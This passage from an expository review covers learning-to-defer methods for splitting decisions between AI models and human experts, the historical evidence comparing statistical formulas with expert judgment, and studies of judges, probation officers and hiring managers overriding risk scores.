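But the guarantee covers the average over all claims, while the organisation cares about accuracy on the claims the system decides alone. Say the system decides 800 of 1,000 claims and defers 200. The sets for the deferred claims contain both possible answers, so they always include the right one. If 950 of the 1,000 sets contain the right answer, only 750 of the 800 automatic decisions are correct, or about 94%.

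The size of the set also doesn't show whether a reviewer would do any better. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, account for reviewers' accuracy in two steps. They choose the coverage level that gives the highest combined accuracy on a sample of cases with expert answers. They then send each deferred case to the expert with the best record of telling apart the answers in the set, so an image that could be a cat or a dog goes to the person who confuses cats and dogs least. The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same right answer. This is a reasonable approximation for photographs of cats but a poor one for valid insurance claims, which can range from a routine vaccination to a disputed operation.

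A deferral rule's choice between model and person can be uncertain. Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply prediction sets to this choice in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, so the rule can return both options when neither is clearly better. They report safer decisions on tasks that include image classification and hate speech detection.

### Choosing between several experts

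With several experts, the ideal rule is to find the one most likely to be right and defer if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. The obvious way to learn this rule is to extend Mozannar and Sontag's loss to have one "defer" output per expert. This loss is still consistent, but it can work very badly.

The shared denominator is part of the reason. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on a type of case and an expert 70%. With one expert, the best shares are 53% for the model's answer and 41% for "defer". With 32 equally good experts, they are 3.8% for the model's answer and 3.0% for each expert. The model's answer still ranks first, but a small estimation error can now reverse the order. Each expert who gets a training case right also increases the size of the adjustments made for that case. Montreuil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts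 whose skills largely overlapped. The classifier alone was right on 90.8% of images, while the system trained with the extended loss was right on 71.2%.

Their own method, which trains an ordinary classifier and a separate yes-or-no estimate of whether each expert will be right, scored 91.9%. If the classifier and the estimates use separate networks, this is essentially the two-model method that Mozannar and Sontag used as a baseline. So with many experts, directly comparing two good estimates can work better than training with a more elegant loss.

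### Three recent benchmark results

Most tests of these methods use simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead uses radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. Many other studies use CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from about 50 people to each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

| Study | Experts | Model alone | People alone | With deferral |
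|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, X-rays | Real radiologists, answers pooled | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Montreuil and colleagues, CIFAR-10H | Recorded answers of real people | 89% | About 95% on average | 96.2% |
| Bary and colleagues, CIFAR-10H | Partly simulated from real people's errors | 91.7% | 99.0% (best expert) | 99.2% (conformal), 99.6% (learned) |

With real radiologists, ordinary learning to defer did no better than the model alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the deferral rule fitted accidental patterns in a small dataset. They then added a third option, deferring while also showing the radiologist the AI's reading. Accuracy rose to 97.5% with 38% of cases deferred, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who always saw the AI's reading.

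That is a large gain, but the rule behind it was probably simple. It did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition, without the image or the AI's output. With so little information, a rule can't pick out difficult X-rays and can only assign each condition to the AI, the radiologist or the radiologist with AI help. A hospital could write such a rule on a sheet of paper, and that may be a good way to draw a boundary. The "radiologist" was a composite, because the researchers pooled the readings of up to ten people. A surrogate loss of the Mozannar–Sontag type reached 94.4% at best, which was worse than a plain prediction of who would be right.

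Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger X-ray collections, where ordinary deferral did help. It reached 95.0% on one, compared with 91.0% for the better of the model and the human, and 95.3% on the other, compared with 94.0%. They used real human readings but simulated the AI's predictions and the effect of its guidance.

Deferral may gain little because each case is decided without what the other party knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be adapted to insurance. A claim belongs in one of four categories, depending on two yes-or-no facts. The software has one fact and the reviewer has only the other, so each can narrow the claim down to two categories and is right half the time. The system will also be right half the time, however it divides the claims between them, while software given both facts would always be right.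 Pugnana and colleagues also tested deferral on about 4,400 chest X-rays, with an expert simulated from real physicians' votes, and found that it barely beat the expert alone. Giving a model the physicians' level of agreement on each condition improved on deferral by up to about five percentage points.

In Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10H test, deferral beat both the model and the average person. The human answers were real, but each "expert" was made up of different people's answers to different images, so the rule couldn't learn any individual's strengths. The classifier was also fairly weak. Mozannar and Sontag note that a well-tuned network can reach 96.2% on CIFAR-10 by itself, which is what Montreuil and colleagues' system reached with human help.

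Bary and colleagues' most accurate learned system reached 99.6% accuracy but deferred every image. It had learned only which person to send each image to. Their conformal method deferred about 49% of images and reached 99.2% accuracy. Moving from the conformal method to the learned one would therefore take roughly 130 extra reviews for each additional correct answer. Few organisations would do that many extra reviews to label photographs, and a table that ranks methods by accuracy alone doesn't show how many reviews each method needs.

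### The cost of expert answers

Training any of these rules requires human decisions on a representative range of cases, including easy ones that the system will never defer. A live system collects human decisions only on the cases it defers (the selective labels problem), so its own data is a poor basis for improving its rule.

In the CIFAR-10H test, the learned methods trained on 50,000 answers per expert. Each participant had labelled only 200 images, so Bary and colleagues generated the training answers from the participants' recorded error patterns. They estimate that the best learned method needs between 11,400 and 25,900 answers per expert, depending on the set-up, to reliably beat their conformal method, which used 1,500. A reviewer who decides 50 claims a day would take about 230 working days to produce 11,400 answers and 30 to produce 1,500.

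One remedy is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag took 5,000 images with human answers, trained a model to predict when a person would be wrong, and used it to fill in the other 50,000. The final system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for an average annotator simulated from the real answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, learned each expert's habits from as few as 20 examples, and accuracy quickly approached the full-data level as they added more. But their ten experts were simulated and made very regular mistakes. On the ten-class datasets, each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. Twenty examples can reveal that pattern, but would reveal much less about a claims handler who struggles with a certain kind of handwritten invoice.

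Another remedy is to ask for fewer answers. Standard training with several experts requires every expert's answer on every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert per case. Their program picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask that expert when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree more about them. On ten public datasets, it matched the accuracy of standard training with about 35–40% as many questions on tasks with two classes and less than 30% as many on tasks with more.

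Much of that saving comes from the researchers' use of one expert per class. Asking one expert per case instead of all of them halves the number of questions on a two-class task and cuts it to about 4% on a task with 26 classes. The experts were simulated here too, each perfect on one class and guessing on the others. The method assumes that the right answers are already available, which isn't true of most disputed claims.

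The study's method of correcting for missing answers is useful more widely. If the program had a one-in-ten chance of asking a question, the method counts the answer ten times, so that on average the sample represents all cases. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of being selected. If a live system never sends confident decisions to staff, those cases have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

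An insurer can fix this by sending a small random sample of its automatic decisions to reviewers. With 850 automatic decisions a day, a 2% sample adds 17 reviews, each representing 50 claims. Over 250 working days, reviewers would judge 4,250 claims that staff would otherwise never see. That is too few to train a complicated rule for each reviewer, but enough to compare people with the model on a few common claim types.

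### From recorded answers to people at work

Benchmarks show that an algorithm can find a good division of labour when the data contains one, and researchers often design the data so that it does. Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a small, fallible classifier, which they describe as common practice, and set the experts' accuracy at about 80%. They explain that the system would rarely defer to much weaker experts, and that nearly perfect experts would make the classifier redundant. Mozannar and Sontag also deliberately limited their CIFAR-10 classifier to 90.5% accuracy. These are sensible ways to compare algorithms, but they don't show whether any particular workplace has reviewers who are better than its model on an identifiable set of cases.

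The usual measure of success also leaves out the cost of review. Pugnana and colleagues set that cost to zero in their main tests, as most of the literature does. Total accuracy can also hide which groups the errors affect. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The rate for African American English was higher by 23 percentage points with the classifier alone, 3 points with a simulated expert, and 45 points when a rule chose between them by confidence.

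The most serious difference is that even studies with real experts usually use answers that people gave earlier, for another purpose. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which defers parts of medical images, states that it uses existing clinician annotations in place of the corrections an expert would make after a deferral. But people's accuracy can change when they know that a system has deferred to them, as the experiments with clinicians and wildlife photographs showed. Before relying on a learned rule, an organisation can check for such a change by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' queue of deferred cases and comparing the reviewers' accuracy on those cases with the accuracy the rule is based on.

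## The record of formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists and sociologists have compared simple formulas with working professionals since the 1920s, mostly on predictions whose outcomes later became known. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave these comparisons their standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Someone must use a file of facts about a person to predict what that person will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Meehl asked which is more accurate, an expert who thinks the file over or a formula that combines the facts the same way every time.

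Meehl concluded that a formula is almost never worse than expert judgment. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that he limited this claim to problems with a few possible outcomes and a fixed set of data. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Meehl also separated collecting information from combining it into a prediction. The dispute is only about whether an expert or a formula should do the combining. An experienced nurse may be the best person to notice that a patient is withdrawn, and a formula can use the nurse's rating as one of its inputs.

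For a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how well patients with schizophrenia would respond. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports the results by outcome. Across all 343 patients, the scale was correct for about 81%, and the psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a case conference, were correct for about 45%. Staff meetings also judged how the patients had done, which probably inflated the staff's score. The psychiatrists' observations were useful, but adding them up on a scale predicted outcomes much better than discussing them did.

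### An early test on parole

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had ever held a job. Each favourable fact earned one point, and the total was the prediction. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

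Prison psychiatrists had access to the same facts and made their own predictions. Recht reports how often two of them were right, compared with a rule that predicted success for any man with at least ten points:

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

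Grove and Meehl count three psychiatrists and say they predicted success slightly better than the points did, but predicted failure much worse. On either account, the points predicted one outcome about as well as the psychiatrists did, and the other better than at least some of them.

The psychiatrists also had an advantage that the percentages don't show. They could call a case uncertain, and did so for a sizable share of the men, while the points gave a prediction for everyone. The psychiatrists in effect deferred their hardest cases, and still did no better overall than the points.

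### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review of studies comparing formulas with expert judgment. It pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in which experts and a formula made predictions about the same people. The experts included doctors, psychologists, parole boards and admissions committees. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of studies and experts in 6–16%.

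In Grove and Meehl's version of the count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the experts. A study counted as favouring one side if the difference was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. No study gave the formula more information than the experts, and most gave the experts more.

Grove and his colleagues had hoped to find fields in which experts do better, but the eight exceptions came from different fields and professions and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance combined with the experts' extra information. Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with the formula. Experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that expertise matters most when the expert meets the person.

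Grove and Meehl also argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The comparative rule for deferral also favours the formula in a tie.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest criteria, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. According to Recht, 52% of those comparisons favoured statistics, 38% showed similar accuracy and 10% favoured the practitioners. The two reviews probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

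Hiring and university admissions show a similar pattern. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and later results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
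| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of applicants usually does somewhat worse on the next group. The strictest correction for this eliminated the differences between formulas and experts for career advancement and other academic results. The difference for job performance remained, at 0.40 for formulas against 0.28 for experts, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations.

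Before any such correction, the experts did better in only one of the 25 samples. University staff's predictions of how graduate students would perform had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. That sample had only 38 students, and the staff had a measure of achievement that the formula didn't use. Grove and Meehl suspected the same combination of chance and extra information in their eight exceptions.

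Kuncel and colleagues think experts are less accurate mainly because they are inconsistent. An assessor may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and very little for the next. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments usually predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's views more consistently. Earlier research they cite also found that judgments contained little or no useful information beyond what a formula extracted from the same facts, so average residual expertise was close to zero.

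### Medical diagnosis and recent AI models

Doctors diagnosing patients do better against formulas than these reviews suggest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis, with 46 comparisons between a statistical rule and clinical judgment. The researchers looked at how many patients each method cleared of the condition and how many of those actually had it.

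In 36 comparisons, the rule and expert judgment missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of these the rule also gave fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but in those two it also gave more false alarms.

One of the larger studies followed 7,940 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lungs. Doctors' own estimates identified 69% of the clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 70% of the patients without one. The Wells score, a widely used checklist, identified 68% of the clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 72% of the patients without one.

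Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to where each method set its threshold for suspecting disease. The doctors had usually examined the patients themselves, so they may also have seen things that the rules left out. Most of the studies had weaknesses, but the most common one would tend to favour the rules. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that a doctor at the bedside can match a short checklist, but it gives little support for the idea that doctors are better.

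Current AI models can read images and notes directly, whereas Meehl's formulas needed a person to record the facts first. Comparing an AI model with a radiologist tests both collecting the facts and combining them into a judgment, so the older results don't automatically apply.

Two comparisons from earlier sections loosely fit the historical pattern. The AI and the pooled radiologists in Sun and colleagues' X-ray test were almost equally accurate, which would count as a tie in the older reviews. GPT-4o beat unaided people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but they were not professional fact-checkers. Neither result is a good guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with professionals.

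### The broken-leg argument

The best-known argument for letting experts make exceptions comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, but it would be absurd to stick to 84%.

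Grove and Meehl accept that such facts shouldn't be ignored just because they are rare. Each kind may be very unusual, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizable group of people.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in 1989 that experts see too many "broken legs", or reasons to override the formula. Grove and Meehl give the arithmetic behind this reply for yes-or-no questions. Where the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so an expert who was right in most of the disagreements would do better overall. The studies show that experts don't do better overall, so their departures from the formula can't usually be right.

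This is sound, but it covers every disagreement between expert and formula, and Grove and Meehl point out that most disagreements may have nothing to do with broken legs. Many could come from the expert weighing ordinary facts inconsistently.

Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Ten are true broken-leg cases, and the expert gets nine of them right. The other 90 disagreements come from the expert's inconsistency, and the expert gets 36 of them right.

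| Who decides the 100 disputed cases | Right |
|---|---|
| Formula decides all | 55 |
| Expert decides all | 45 |
| Expert decides the ten broken-leg cases, formula the rest | 63 |
| Formula decides the ten broken-leg cases, expert the rest | 37 |

As in the published studies, the formula outperforms the expert overall, here by ten cases, but the best policy still uses the expert for a few cases. The last row illustrates Grove and Meehl's warning that persuading experts to stop making broken-leg exceptions could make them less accurate if they went on weighing ordinary facts as before.

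In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. Researchers have since measured what happens when judges and probation officers override risk scores. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that organisations record the reason for every departure from a formula, which would let them check whether the stated exceptions were any good.

#### A certain fact and a suggestive one

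The reply holds to a degree that depends on how strong the new fact is as evidence. An 84% chance of going to the cinema means odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a new fact justifies changing the prediction only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among similar people who stay at home as among those who go.

The hip cast easily passes this test because, as Grove and Meehl stress, both the fact and its effect are certain. Anyone can see the cast, and almost nobody wearing one goes to the cinema.

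Now suppose a colleague says that the professor looked tired. Perhaps 40% of people who stay home look tired beforehand, compared with 20% of those who go. Looking tired is twice as common among those who stay, so the odds that he goes fall from 5.25:1 to about 2.6:1, and he still has a 72% chance of going. Someone who predicts that he will stay home has used real information but will still be wrong 72% of the time. If the colleague is a poor judge of tiredness, the remark should change the odds even less.

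Experts in courts, clinics and admissions offices usually have facts that are too weak to justify overriding a formula. In Burgess's data, among men with at least 16 points, 67 succeeded on parole for each one who failed. A parole board member who distrusts such a man's manner should predict failure only if that manner is more than 67 times as common among men who reoffend as among those who don't. Hardly any impression from an interview could be that informative. A credible report that the man is planning a robbery might be, and a parole board should be able to act on it.

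Dawes, Faust and Meehl's reply is therefore a convincing argument against following hunches that contradict a formula's high-confidence prediction, but it doesn't justify a system that can't take a decisive fact into account. Grove and Meehl themselves advised experts to override a formula only occasionally and for clear-cut reasons.

### Why average scores favour formulas

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost by definition from how Meehl set up the problem. If 100 insurance claims have identical recorded facts and 70 are valid, the best policy based on those facts is to pay them all, which gives 70 right decisions. Claims staff who pay 70 and refuse 30 without further information will on average get 58 right (49 payments and 9 refusals).

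The same argument applies to every group of claims with identical facts. In each group, the best decision depends only on the share of valid claims and on how the organisation scores mistakes. A formula can estimate that share from past claims. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree to judge decisions by an average score, the score determines the best rule.

The argument assumes that the expert and the formula have the same information. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, the experts had more, so logic alone didn't guarantee the result. The experts could have used their extra information to beat the formula, but the studies found that they rarely did.

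The argument is no longer convincing when one of Recht's conditions fails, and the reason depends on which one. For example, if the possible answers are too varied to list, as when a therapist decides what to say next, there may be no past success rate to look up for each one.

If a decisive fact isn't in machine-readable form, an expert may be able to distinguish claims for which the formula has the same data. Suppose a staff member phones the clinic about each of the 100 claims, then correctly pays 60 of the 70 valid ones and refuses 25 of the 30 invalid ones. That is 85 correct decisions, compared with 70 for the formula. The advantage lasts only until someone records the clinic's answers as an input to the formula. Recht notes that large language models can now process detailed medical records, so more and more information counts as machine-readable.

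Recht points out two other problems with scoring by averages. A doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out, and people affected by a decision care more about their own result than about the average. Grove and Meehl answer the second point with a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or one with five. He will choose the one with a single bullet, even though no average is involved. This is a good answer to the claim that statistics are irrelevant to individuals, but it doesn't help if the formula predicts the wrong thing, such as reoffending when the judge also has to consider whether a sentence is fair.

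The argument also depends on the future resembling the past. Recht warns that medical risk scores can become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring, because the main components of job performance have been stable. They add that a simple formula stays useful unless a factor that used to help performance starts to hurt it. Change also affects expert judgment. Grove and Meehl observe that staff turnover alters the "subjective equation" a clinic applies to its patients.

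### Average accuracy and deferred cases

Almost all of this evidence compares experts and formulas across every case in a study. Setting a deferral boundary requires comparing them on only the cases the system would send to a person. The result there can be the opposite, as it was for group B in the earlier insurance example.

In several studies, experts could reserve judgment on difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all. Grove and colleagues excluded these comparisons because experts who skip hard cases look more accurate than they are. This made the comparisons fairer, but it also removed some of the evidence most relevant to deferral, in which the system can skip hard cases and leave them to the expert. A score averaged over all cases can't show how well the system or the expert would do on the cases each would handle.

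The odds calculation gives one reason to expect experts to do better on deferred cases than the historical record implies. If the formula gives a claim a 55% chance of being valid, a fact only 1.3 times as common among invalid claims as among valid ones is enough to change the best decision. A hunch too weak to overturn a 98% prediction could therefore be valuable here. But experts don't become more consistent when a case is difficult, and a case may be difficult because the available facts are weak evidence, whoever judges them.

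Another study in the review by Sanders and colleagues covered 8,138 emergency patients with a possible clot in the lungs. Doctors judged 67% of them to be at low risk, and 3.0% of that group had a clot. A strict checklist cleared only 24% of the patients, but just 1.3% of those had one. The checklist would be a poor replacement for doctors because it would send three quarters of the patients for further tests. It might work well as the automatic part of a divided system, clearing about 1,950 patients and missing about 25 clots. Whether doctors should decide on the other 6,200 depends on how accurate they are with those patients, which can't be worked out from their results for all 8,138.

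## What happened when officials overrode scores

Most older studies collected separate predictions from an expert and a formula. In many courts, probation offices and hiring departments, officials now see a score or recommendation and can override it. Records of these overrides show how officials use that freedom in real decisions, but it is often hard to tell whether they use it well.

### The missing outcomes in bail

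After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The selective labels problem is severe here because court records show whether a defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again only if the judge released them. When a judge detains someone against an algorithm's advice, the records can't show whether the judge prevented a crime or jailed a harmless person.

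*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record, and it recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

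A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people overall. To set this preference aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 84% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 84% with the lowest scores. Whichever has less misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) among the people released is the better predictor.

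This comparison still requires an estimate of how people would have behaved if the algorithm had released them but a judge detained them. The researchers produced one in three steps:

1. They took all defendants below a given score, such as those for whom the algorithm recommended release. The court's shift system assigns cases to judges almost at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone in this group and others release fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave an expected misconduct rate of 13.8% if judges released the whole group.
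2. They repeated this for other score cut-offs. For all defendants together, the expected rate was 14.7%. Joining up these estimates gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate that a judge might choose.
3. They subtracted the algorithm's rate from each judge's actual rate, then estimated how many judges were truly above or below zero, allowing for luck in each judge's limited number of cases.

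If a judge released 84% of defendants and 17% of those released committed misconduct, the judge would be about three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

When judges overrode the algorithm, about 90% of them did worse than it and 10% did better. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, compared with an expected 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

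The main result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption of a straight line. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Judges might also have had goals other than preventing misconduct, though the law there doesn't let them consider any. When each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

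### How the better judges differed

The data were too noisy to rate individual judges reliably, so the researchers separated judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's level for this weaker group and 1.5 points below it for the others. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared. But it isn't only luck, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half.

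The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor didn't predict performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among the many characteristics the researchers tested, so it may be a coincidence.

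Judges received a written report that included facts the algorithm did not use, and the groups used those facts differently. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less on race.

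To check this, Angelova and colleagues modelled each group of judges' habits using only the facts available to the algorithm. If the judges had followed those habits, the two groups would have had almost the same misconduct rates. In practice, the better judges did better than their modelled habits and the weaker judges did worse. The better judges therefore seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, while such information mostly added noise to the weaker judges' decisions.

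Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate didn't change noticeably.

Two features of this court limit what it shows about expertise in general. Judges usually decided from the report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to find out more. The better judges were also more likely to order drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker ones relied more on cash bail. Some of the better judges' advantage may therefore come from conditions that improved defendants' behaviour rather than from better predictions.

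### Overrides in federal probation

US federal probation officers use a 15-item tool to place people at one of four risk levels, which determine how closely officers supervise them. Officers can change the level if a supervisor approves. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 259,571 people and found that officers had overridden the tool for 10.6% of them. About 99% of these overrides raised the risk level.

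Slightly over half of the overrides were policy overrides, which apply to groups named in the federal courts' rules. Most of these involved people convicted of sex offences, and the rest people with severe mental illness, persistent violence, or a long criminal record at a young age. The other overrides were discretionary, and an officer had to justify each one in writing.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is roughly the chance that a person who later had a new arrest was at a higher risk level than a person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table covers only the people whose level officers changed:

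| Type of override | People | New arrest within two years | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offences | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the damage came from the sex offence overrides. They put 93% of the people concerned at the highest level, so the levels barely distinguished between them. This is weak evidence about officers' judgment, because a blanket practice will have this effect whoever applies it. The practice may also have been aimed at rare but very serious crimes, whereas the study counted any new arrest.

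Discretionary overrides are a better test of judgment. They also reduced accuracy, though much less. The most common reason officers gave was substance abuse, cited in 25% of cases. The tool already takes substance abuse into account, so these officers were probably counting it twice.

Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make justified overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. That argument doesn't work, because both sets of levels describe the same people, so the overall rate has to be the same. Closer supervision can also uncover more offences, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

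The tendency to raise risk levels doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues summarise, 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy still fell.

### A randomised trial that favoured the judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature bond, for which the defendant pays no deposit. The trial randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

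Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. Because chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, that number should be about the same with and without one. If the judge releases 60 of these 75 defendants without a recommendation and 58 with one, then cash bail was unnecessary for 15 people in the first group and 17 in the second. Researchers can calculate this difference of two without knowing that the true total is 75.

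Without seeing the PSA's recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it made the judge agree 5.6 percentage points more often but didn't significantly change the error rate.

No defendants in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Even across that range, the PSA would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The number of people with a new arrest after release would not have differed significantly. The judge was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, including when the two are equally bad, the overall comparison was inconclusive. The claim in the paper's abstract that replacing the judge gives worse performance is therefore a little too strong.

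The two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release the same share of people as each judge, which tests only how well it ranks them. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its cut-off is too strict. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would have a new arrest if released:

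| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | New arrest after release | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Score, strict cut-off | 50 | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| Score, judge's rate of cash bail | 30 | 18 | 13 | 31 |

The score does better than the judge in the last row and worse in the row above it, although it ranks defendants the same way in both. The comparison also depends on how errors are weighted. If a new arrest is three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, the strict score has a weighted error total of 53 and the judge 65, so the strict score becomes the better choice.

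The studies also differ in other ways. The city's algorithm was developed and tested on local defendants, while the PSA is used in many places. The bail study counted missed hearings as well as new arrests and treated people who paid bail as released. The main Dane County results count only new arrests and treat any cash bail as the harsh decision. Dane County's judge may also have been unusually good, like the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm in the city.

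### Hiring managers and a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The firms' main concern was turnover, because they paid for weeks of training and half of new workers left within about 99 days. Among workers who had left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

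The researchers counted an override whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. Managers with more overrides hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar to those of other managers. If managers had been using good private information, more overrides should have meant better hires. At the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

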